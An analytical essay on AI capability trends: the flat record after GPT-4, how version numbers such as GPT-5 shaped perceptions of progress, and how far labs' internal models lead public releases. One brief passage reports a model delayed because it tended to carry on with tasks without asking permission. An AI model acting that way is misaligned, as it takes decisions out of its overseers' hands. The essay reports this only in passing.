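On this measure, GPT-4 lost its record after 237 days, Claude 3 Opus never held the record, and the flat stretch runs from November 2023 to June 2024. The horizon doubled 1.8 times from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or once every eight and a half months. At roughly five ECI points per doubling, that is a gain of nine points, much closer to the eight-point gain in the new ECI data than to the 3.8-point gain in the old data. The comparison probably overstates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ability, since Claude models tend to be better at coding than their overall ability predicts.

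An inflated score for GPT-4 explains some of the flat year, but probably not all of it, because the horizons also grew little. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon only 20% longer than GPT-4's. The first GPT-4 Turbo reached 8.6 minutes, but that may have been luck, since the January version fell back to 5.4.

### Rivals that were still catching up

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 54 models came out between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and none of them set a record. This long gap is weak evidence about the pace of progress because so few of the models were serious contenders. Only two came within five points of GPT-4, and both were newer versions of GPT-4. The best model from any other developer was Anthropic's Claude Instant, which scored 121.1 in August 2023.

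Scores below the record rose quickly. Anthropic's score rose from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus, a rate of 11 points a year. The best score among *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, rose at almost the same rate, from 109.7 in February 2023 to 118.0 in December. Some of the gain was in efficiency. Mistral 7B, from September 2023, slightly outscored Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February, with about a ninth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

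These rates don't show how fast the frontier could have moved, because following is usually easier than leading. Rivals already knew from GPT-4 that its level was achievable. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, gives two possible explanations for the long lead: GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, and competition was weaker than it later became. Both are plausible, and either would keep the record flat while most developers were improving.

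OpenAI's lead over its rivals explains why they set no records, but not why OpenAI failed to beat its own model. OpenAI released the first GPT-4 Turbo during the flat stretch, and it scored 0.2 points below the original GPT-4. That difference is far too small to show which model was better, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

### Could better models have been waiting?

The third possible explanation is that developers had better models and didn't release them. Google had a rival to GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, which it announced on 6 December 2023 but didn't release until February 2024. In *Google's Gemini Advanced*, Willison quotes a review from that month in which Mollick said that no earlier model had come particularly close to GPT-4. Epoch AI has no score for Gemini Ultra. If it was slightly better than GPT-4, dating it to its announcement would end the flat stretch 85 days earlier, after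 267 days, but the record would still have risen very little.

Google's next model had a smaller effect. According to Epoch AI's July 2026 data, Google first published Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, and the May 2024 version scored 127.2, a point above GPT-4. If the February version was just as good, the flat stretch ended two weeks before Claude 3 Opus was released.

It is harder to know what OpenAI had internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it, so delays could have flattened the record only if the company held back GPT-4's successors for even longer. If OpenAI had built a much better conventional model by early 2024, its next major releases should have shown a large jump. Instead, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each raised the record by little more than a point.

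Reports from late 2024, several of them summarised by Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, also cast doubt on the idea of large hidden gains. The Information reported that OpenAI's next major model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. So the labs did have unreleased models, some of them better than the public ones, but these had disappointed their developers. The reports describe the autumn of 2024 and are only indirect evidence about the year before.

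OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6, 11.4 points above GPT-4 after almost two years of work, or 5.8 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 18 times as much computation as GPT-4's. o1 had already scored higher, at 142.7.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for hidden progress, since OpenAI must have been developing the method for some time before it released o1-mini in September 2024. But they could explain the flat year only if a reasoning model as good as o1-mini already existed by February 2024, seven months before the release.

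### The faster trend from 2024

The flat year came just before a clear acceleration. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. On a standard measure that penalises extra complexity, the two-line model beat a single line in 90% of resampled datasets.

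The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. Its 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to 19 August 2024, so the faster period could have begun at almost any point in the flat stretch or the months after it. The earlier line is also based on only six models, four of them from before 2023.

That dataset's single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro probably shifted the breakpoint towards spring. It was dated 24 May 2024 and had a score of 132.3, four points above the record GPT-4o had set eleven days earlier. The September 2026 data list two versions of the model, one from May 2024 at 127.2 and one from September 2024 at 132.7. The earlier dataset had therefore placed the autumn rise in May.

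Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each dataset and checked how well they predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two lines described the data best, one for non-reasoning models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which also started with a one-off jump. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

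Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with values interpolated between records, and its main conclusions held. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning models can't fully explain the faster progress in 2024, however. From Claude 3 Opus in February to an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 7.8 points, or 12 points a year, which is twice their long-run rate. Either non-reasoning models also improved faster for a while, or they were catching up after a delay.

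### How much of the year was really slow?

Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.2 points between the release dates of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while the record rose by 0.3. GPT-4 was 3.2 points above the line and Claude 3 Opus was 2.7 points below it. By this rough estimate, slightly more than half of the 5.9-point shortfall comes from GPT-4's high starting point, which isn't evidence of how hard or easy progress was in the following year.

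The remaining 2.7 points, equal to about five months of progress at that rate, are the part that could be a real slowdown. Non-reasoning models were back on the trend line by late September 2024, which is consistent with delayed releases but also with a real pause followed by a burst of progress. The division is only approximate because Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, so some had to fall below it and others above.

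How slow the year was also depends on whether GPT-4 was as good as its score of 126.2 or scored that high by luck. If it was that good, the best available ability barely changed for almost a year while other developers caught up. If its true level was 122 or 123, and Claude 3 Opus's score is about right, the frontier advanced by roughly four points. METR's horizons for the best model of the period are equivalent to a gain of one to three points. Together, this evidence suggests that the frontier advanced by between one and five points that year. That is slower than the average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and much slower than the 14 points a year since September 2024, but it is several times the rise the chart shows.

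## How do version numbers and small updates change the impression?

People can conclude that AI has stalled even while record scores are rising. Many did in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The model set a record on the ECI, scoring within 0.1 points of the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to that period's records. But its name had the first new whole number since GPT-4, so people expected a correspondingly large improvement.

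### One large step or many small ones

Most people judge a new model against the best one they already have, so they notice only the latest step. Their expectations of a whole-number version come from earlier whole-number versions, which were years apart. The more often a developer releases improvements, the smaller each step gets, and the harder it is for any one model to meet those expectations. A gain of 24 points looks enormous in one release, but if it is spread evenly over ten releases, many users wouldn't notice each 2.4-point step.

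OpenAI's models gained almost exactly that much between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Gain over the model above | Gain since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 23.8 |

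GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was eight times as large as its gain over o3. Including smaller releases that the table leaves out, OpenAI raised its own record eight times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, by an average of three points. The final step, from o3-pro to GPT-5, was 2.5 points, so by this measure GPT-5 was an ordinary release despite its major version number.

Competition would have made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look small even if OpenAI had released nothing in between. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was only 3.1 points behind GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the comparison was unfair because commentators compared GPT-5 with rivals from the previous few months, but GPT-4 with much older technology. OpenAI already had a far better unreleased model when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so the public went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within a few months,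 and progress looked faster than it was.

People may also remember the jump to GPT-4 as more obvious than it seemed at the time. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Karpathy says such prompts existed, but clear examples were hard to find.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". In Krietzberg's *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, John Licato, who directs an AI lab at the University of South Florida, disagreed: "This is GPT-4.2." His complaint was largely about the name. He accepted that the model was better than earlier ones but expected it to disappoint people "given that it's the big version number". Another computer scientist, David Bader, told Krietzberg that improvements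 were slowing down and were less dramatic than in the first few releases.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a fuller case for a slowdown later that month in a New Yorker essay, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Newport writes that the leaps in GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from more pretraining, but that this approach began to give diminishing returns. Developers then turned to *post-training*, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He thinks this raised benchmark scores without producing the large practical gains of earlier years, and that AI might not get much better for a while. He also cites Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" and didn't hear many companies saying that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's.

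Some coverage went further than its evidence. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, wrote that the technology wasn't really getting better. The article relied mainly on Marcus's remarks, another academic's speculation, a survey from before GPT-5 and a comment Bill Gates made in 2023, none of which measured how much GPT-5 had improved.

New Scientist reported that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's. When Obsolete asked for examples, the journalist named two. On MMLU, the score had risen from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and by only a few points since. On HumanEval, a programming test, it had risen from zero with GPT-3 to 67% with GPT-4 and 93.4% with GPT-5. But after GPT-4, scores could rise by at most 14 points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so no model could have repeated the earlier jumps. GPT-5 eliminated four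 fifths of the remaining failures on HumanEval.

The disappointment may have influenced policy. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete also quotes an AI safety advocate who was surprised by how many people in Washington already regarded the model as a failure. The timing suggests a link, but Sacks may already have held this view.

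### Comparing whole generations

A fairer way to judge whether GPT-5 deserved its name is to compare its improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. Epoch AI did this with METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from roughly nine seconds to five minutes, and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, to roughly 2 hours 17 minutes.

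The second jump was smaller, but it took less time. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second, which gives no sign of a slowdown.

It isn't even certain which of the two jumps was larger, because the size of both depends on GPT-4's horizon. If the estimate of 5.4 minutes is too high, the first jump was smaller than estimated and the second was larger. The two jumps would be equal if GPT-4's true horizon was about 4.5 minutes, which is well within METR's range of 2.5 to 9.7.

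Epoch AI also compared scores on individual benchmarks and found dramatic improvements in both generations, but it attached several caveats:

- It wanted to capture the progress people perceived, so it picked benchmarks that were prominent in each period, especially ones on which the older model had struggled. This makes large gains likely in both periods.
- Few benchmarks are useful for all three models, since most of those on which GPT-3 could score at all were nearly at their ceiling by 2025. The comparison therefore uses different tests for each generation.
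- It counted gains in percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.
- For three benchmarks it had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later versions, which probably understates GPT-5's gain.

Epoch AI describes the benchmark comparison as difficult and subjective without a much more thorough statistical analysis. The comparison is reasonable evidence against the claim that GPT-5 hardly improved on GPT-4, but it can't show which generation improved more. The time horizon is better suited to that question, though it covers mostly software tasks.

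### How OpenAI chose the names

OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to several models, including Orion, which it released as GPT-4.5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that the model never showed a large enough improvement across the board.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a different reason. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Chen said that the company predicts what a tenfold increase in training computation should achieve, and that the model matched what a GPT-4.5 should be. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes an OpenAI discussion in which a speaker described each major number as "a 100x increment". On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is half of a hundredfold one, so the rule amounts to

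version number = 4 + ½ log₁₀(training computation / GPT-4's training computation)

Ten times GPT-4's computation gives exactly 4.5, and Epoch AI's estimate of 18 times gives 4.6. The name therefore fits the rule, whatever OpenAI had first hoped to call the model. But the rule is based on how much computation went into a model, which doesn't directly measure how good the model is.

Reasoning models had no place on this scale. When it introduced o1-preview in September 2024, OpenAI (2024) said the new models represented a new level of capability, so it was "resetting the counter back to 1". It planned to continue the GPT series alongside them. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Bob McGrew as saying, "I think we're terrible at naming". The o-series accounted for 18.5 of the 23.8 points that OpenAI's record gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so anyone who waited for the next GPT number to judge progress would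 have missed more than three quarters of that gain.

Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for o3, which it announced in December 2024, and that o3 would probably have seemed more worthy of the name than the model that eventually got it. That may be right, even though o3 was the weaker model, because the public would have compared it with o1 and GPT-4o and wouldn't already have seen part of the improvement in intermediate releases.

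Release timing alone could also have made GPT-5 look like a larger jump. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-5 would be a system that included o3, and that OpenAI would no longer release o3 by itself (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI released o3 separately anyway two months later. If it had kept to the plan and also held back o4-mini and o3-pro, the same GPT-5 would have raised the company's record by 7.3 points instead of 2.5.

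The GPT-5 released in August was a family of models. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a *router* that chose between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* pairs six of the new models with the older ones they succeeded. Epoch AI has scores for both models in four of these pairs.

| Older model | Score | Successor | Score | Change |
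|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 150.0 | +2.9 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | +2.8 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | GPT-5 mini | 145.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 130.9 | GPT-5 nano | 141.1 | +10.3 |

GPT-5's apparent improvement therefore depended on which model someone had used before. A subscriber who relied on o3 gained about three points. A free user who had only used GPT-4o, which scored about 129, could gain some 20 points, but only when the router sent the question to the reasoning model. Even so, Newport reports that more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back.

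The chart also depends on how variants within a model family are dated. Epoch AI dates GPT-5 Pro to 7 October 2025, but OpenAI announced it together with GPT-5 on 7 August, for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. Using the August date removes the small October record from the chart.

### Did the name exaggerate progress?

Some critics thought the name GPT-5 made progress look faster than it was. They had expected GPT-5 to be a much larger pretrained model, trained with a hundred times as much computation as GPT-4. They believed OpenAI had tried and failed to build such a model, then gave the name to a product that combined the kinds of model it already had.

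Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training computation than its predecessor. If so, OpenAI's hundredfold rule would have given it a lower number than GPT-4.5. Most leading models since GPT-4, including o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's computation. Under the same rule, a model with exactly three times as much would be GPT-4.2, the number Licato suggested.

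Numbering versions by results gives a very different number. Time horizon increased 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that counts as one whole version, the 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 counts as 0.9 versions, and GPT-5 should have been called GPT-4.9.

Post-training can explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models can reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining computation, though the figure is rough and varies by benchmark. It thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and computing power to use them at GPT-4.5's scale and was under competitive pressure to release something soon. So the critics were right that the meaning of the version number had changed, but low training computation isn't evidence of low ability.

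Later results are more informative, because a model's name can hide a stall only temporarily. The industry's record ECI score rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while turned out to be wrong, at least for the abilities the ECI measures.

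Marcus's doubt about usefulness is harder to settle, since benchmark scores can rise without much benefit to companies. Obsolete, which defends GPT-5, acknowledges METR research suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while making them feel faster. It would help to run a blind test in which people did their own work with GPT-4 or GPT-5 without knowing which they had. That would remove the effect of the name, though it would measure preferences as well as ability. In OpenAI's comparison, outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro to the standard reasoning model 68% of the time, although the two are only 0.3 points apart on the ECI.

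### Point releases after GPT-5

After GPT-5, OpenAI released a new numbered version every eight weeks on average. The table covers the main model of each version, without the Pro variants.

| Version | Release date | ECI score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
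| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | +2.4 |

Most of these steps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so almost any one release, taken alone, might not be an improvement. The total gain of 11 points is far too large for that uncertainty to explain, since even the bottom of GPT-5.6 Sol's range is almost nine points above GPT-5.

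When the version number rose by 0.1, the score on the index changed by between −0.4 and 3.7 points. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-5, but OpenAI had also changed its fast model so that it could reason before answering difficult questions. A new whole number doesn't reliably bring a larger gain either. Anthropic gained 5.0 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, but only 3.9 from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. Version numbers don't always rise over time, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, with almost the same score.

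Models with the same version number can also differ more than models named a generation apart. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast version, scored 143.6, lower than o3's score from a year earlier. In June 2026, OpenAI replaced the model names in ChatGPT's menu with levels of "Intelligence", according to 新智元's *ChatGPT突然改版！奥特曼：IPO不着急* (2026). Users who choose a level may not notice when it switches to a new model.

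A missing version number isn't evidence of a technical stall. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want) and tended to carry on with tasks without asking permission.

Measuring progress by version can be misleading, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". Lee's score of 166 put it 16 points above GPT-5, a gain one-third smaller than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the step to GPT-6 took 13 months instead of 29, so OpenAI's flagship models had improved faster, by about 15 points a year instead of 10.

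## How far ahead of public models are the ones inside the labs?

Growth rates such as OpenAI's 15 points a year come from released models. They match the rate of progress inside a lab only if the lab's lead over public models stays the same length. They understate private progress if the lead is growing and overstate it if the lead is shrinking.

### How a changing lag alters the slope

Let I(t) be the ability of the best internal model at time t, and P(t) the ability of the best public one. The lag L is how far back one has to go to find a time when the best internal model was only as good as today's best public model:

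P(t) = I(t − L)

If internal ability starts at I₀ and rises by a constant g points a year, then

P(t) = I₀ + g × (t − L)

slope of the public series = g × (1 − dL/dt)

Here dL/dt is the number of months the lag grows per month. If the lag is constant, dL/dt is zero and the two slopes are equal. A growing lag lowers the public slope. If the lag grows by a month every month, the public series is flat, however fast the internal models improve.

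Suppose internal ability rises by 14 points a year while the lag grows steadily from two months to six. Then dL/dt is 4/12, or one third, and public ability rises by 14 × 2/3 = 9.3 points that year. The other 4.7 points are in models the public can't use. If the lag instead shrinks from six months to two, public ability rises by 18.7 points, and an observer would see progress accelerate even though the rate inside the labs hadn't changed.

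| Lag at the start of the year | Lag at the end | Internal gain | Public gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 14 | 14 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 14 | 9.3 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 14 | 18.7 |
| 2 months | 14 months | 14 | 0 |

The same formula applies to the staircase that regular releases produce. The lag grows by a month every month between releases, then drops all at once on release day.

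The lag affects the slope only while it is changing, so it distorts short periods much more than long ones. A four-month increase in the lag cuts the public slope from 14 points a year to 4.7 if it happens within six months, but only to 12.8 if it is spread over four years. A shrinking lag can produce only a limited amount of false acceleration, because the lag can't fall below zero.

Because of that limit, shorter lags may have contributed to the acceleration of 2024 but can't account for all of it. In Epoch AI's two-line fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. To explain the whole difference, the lag would have had to shrink by 17 months in those 20 months. Even if a ten-month lag had vanished, the public record would have risen by only about 12.5 points a year.

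### Known release lags

Developers seldom publish the internal dates needed to measure a lag. Three of the four figures in the next table come from *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The other is based on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that "Sonnet" had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier.

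| Model | Starting milestone | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Existence of the internal project Q*, by November 2023 | Release of the first o1 models, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | General release, June 2024 (or October 2024 for the updated version) | 2 to 5 months (or 6 to 9) |
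| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal deployment | Publication of evaluation results | About 1 month |

The rows use different milestones, so they don't show that lags fell from seven months to one. GPT-4's seven months include the training and testing after pretraining. For Mythos Preview, the count starts when Anthropic's staff already had a working model and ends when outsiders could read the results, although most still couldn't use the model.

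Q* was an early stage of the work that led to o1. The ten months measure how long OpenAI kept that work to itself, and a model as good as o1 may have existed for a much shorter time. The end point is also debatable, because OpenAI didn't release the full version of o1 until December 2024, 13 months after November 2023.

Amodei's remark could refer to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June 2024 or to the updated version released that October, so the lag could be anywhere from two months to nine. He also didn't specify whether "training" meant pretraining alone or included the later stages. If it included them, Anthropic had a nearly finished model for the whole lag, unlike OpenAI with GPT-4.

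The end of pretraining has also become a worse guide to when a model reached its ability. Developers track pretraining with the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a striking example: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. (In Epoch AI's September data, the two models are 18 points apart instead of 22.)

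GPT-4o and o3 were released 11 months apart, so if o3 was built on a base model as old as GPT-4o's, it came out at least 11 months after its pretraining ended. But for much of that time OpenAI may have had nothing as good as o3. More of GPT-4's ability came from pretraining, so its seven-month lag is probably a better estimate of how long OpenAI had a much better model than the public did.

### Is the lead two months or six?

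Outside observers commonly guess that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. Buck Shlegeris, main author of the Redwood essay, gives a much smaller figure, about 2.5 months, for a slightly different quantity. He would find a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, as useful as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months or so. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

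The 2.5 months measure how useful the information would be for making AI go well, so they can't simply be used as L in the formula. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside information is how companies train models to behave safely, followed by what the models can do. He already hears a lot from friends at AI companies, which lowers the value of a job there, and an employee of one company would still know little about the others. Shlegeris and Anders don't think staff now learn about capabilities much earlier than outsiders, because companies usually release models soon after training and evaluating them.

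Obsolete similarly reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT with technology that was nearly a year old, but that after GPT-4, competition led developers to release new models almost as soon as they had trained them. This is plausible for ordinary models, but o1 is a partial exception, since OpenAI kept a new training method secret for most of a year while its rivals were catching up.

If lags did shrink after GPT-4, hidden progress is a weaker explanation for the flat year that followed. Suppose the lag fell from seven months to three over that year. Public ability would then have risen a third faster than internal ability, and the public gain of one to five points would mean an internal gain of only about one to four.

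METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the internal models that they confirmed were their most capable at the time. METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May.

So within two to three months, outsiders could read about models roughly as good as the best these labs had in February and March. That fits Shlegeris's figure better than a general lead of six months. The lag may have been longer for models the public could use, because developers also document restricted releases such as Claude Mythos Preview. The result also depends on the companies having told METR about all their best models, and "significantly" does not rule out a small lead.

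Six months may still be the right figure for particular abilities. In July 2025, for example, an internal OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, well before the company's public models were expected to do so. But a model can be months ahead in mathematics and still be unpleasant to use for ordinary work, since much of the training that makes it pleasant to use comes late. It is also hard to see why any OpenAI staff would want Claude Code, a rival's public coding tool, if they had a model that was six months ahead at everything.

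### The same lag can hide more progress

A lead in months and a lead in ability are different things. With steady progress, they are related by

internal lead in points = g × L

so a lag of constant length is worth more points when progress is faster. The next table gives the lead at three rates: Epoch AI's estimate for non-reasoning models, its estimate for the record since September 2024, and double the latter.

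| Rate of progress | Lead after 1 month | Lead after 2.5 months | Lead after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 14 points a year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| 28 points a year | 2.3 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

Fourteen points is the distance from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 13 months later.

The fastest rate in the table may be realistic for at least one lab. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR studied data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when the analysis included other labs' models. If Anthropic's earlier pace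 was 14 points a year, a three-month lag would now mean a gap of 3.9 to 10.2 points, up from 3.5.

A public chart shows an acceleration inside a lab late. Suppose that progress inside the lab suddenly doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and the lag stays at three months. For those three months, public ability keeps rising at the old rate, while the lab's lead doubles from 3.5 points to 7, even though no release has been delayed. The public series speeds up only after that.

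METR's investigation also gave a little evidence of how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of public ones. METR published a graph based on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks and models. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that two unnamed internal models had the same dates as public ones but scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at the graph's recent trend of 29 points a year, or six weeks at 14 points a year.

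The commenter took each pair to be two versions of the same pretrained model. If that is right, the gap measures how much ability Anthropic lost or left out when it prepared the public version, perhaps because it made the model smaller and cheaper to run. It doesn't measure how far Anthropic's newest internal model was ahead of every model on sale. Another unnamed model on the graph scored much better, and dprkay assumed it belonged to the more powerful Mythos family.

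Outsiders can't learn much more from this graph. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it contained information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

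### Reports of much stronger models in late 2026

By the autumn, people inside the labs were describing a much larger lead than METR had found in the spring. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released.

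This is good evidence that a substantial lead existed. The article has many sources, and neither company denied having stronger models in the replies that Mills quotes. Both labs had also released new flagship models earlier that month, so the lag should have been near its shortest. But the article doesn't quantify "far more powerful", and it gives no test scores or dates for the internal models. Its sources were worried about safety, so they may have been thinking mainly of dangerous abilities such as hacking.

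The companies' replies suggest two kinds of delay that would flatten a chart of public models. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. This would lengthen the lag and lower the public slope while internal progress continued, so the gap between its internal and public models would grow. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. That kind of delay also slows internal progress, so it reduces g instead of increasing L and wouldn't widen the gap.

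OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also provide evidence of an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

The length of that gap in months depends heavily on the rate of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data for released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.01 took five and a half months at the old rate and takes just over three weeks at the new one.

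Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against release dates, so a shrinking lag could in principle have steepened the line, but it can't have contributed much. The lag would have to shrink by six months every month to make constant internal progress look like a sevenfold acceleration, and a six-month lag would be gone after one month.

LessWrong user gw (2026) offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud in similar terms. If gw is right, part of the hidden progress before 2026 was in methods that OpenAI hadn't yet combined in any finished model, so neither a list of internal models nor L would have reflected it.

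### From a proof to a lag

Mathematics provides the most visible evidence of what unreleased models can do, since anyone with the training can check a proof. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

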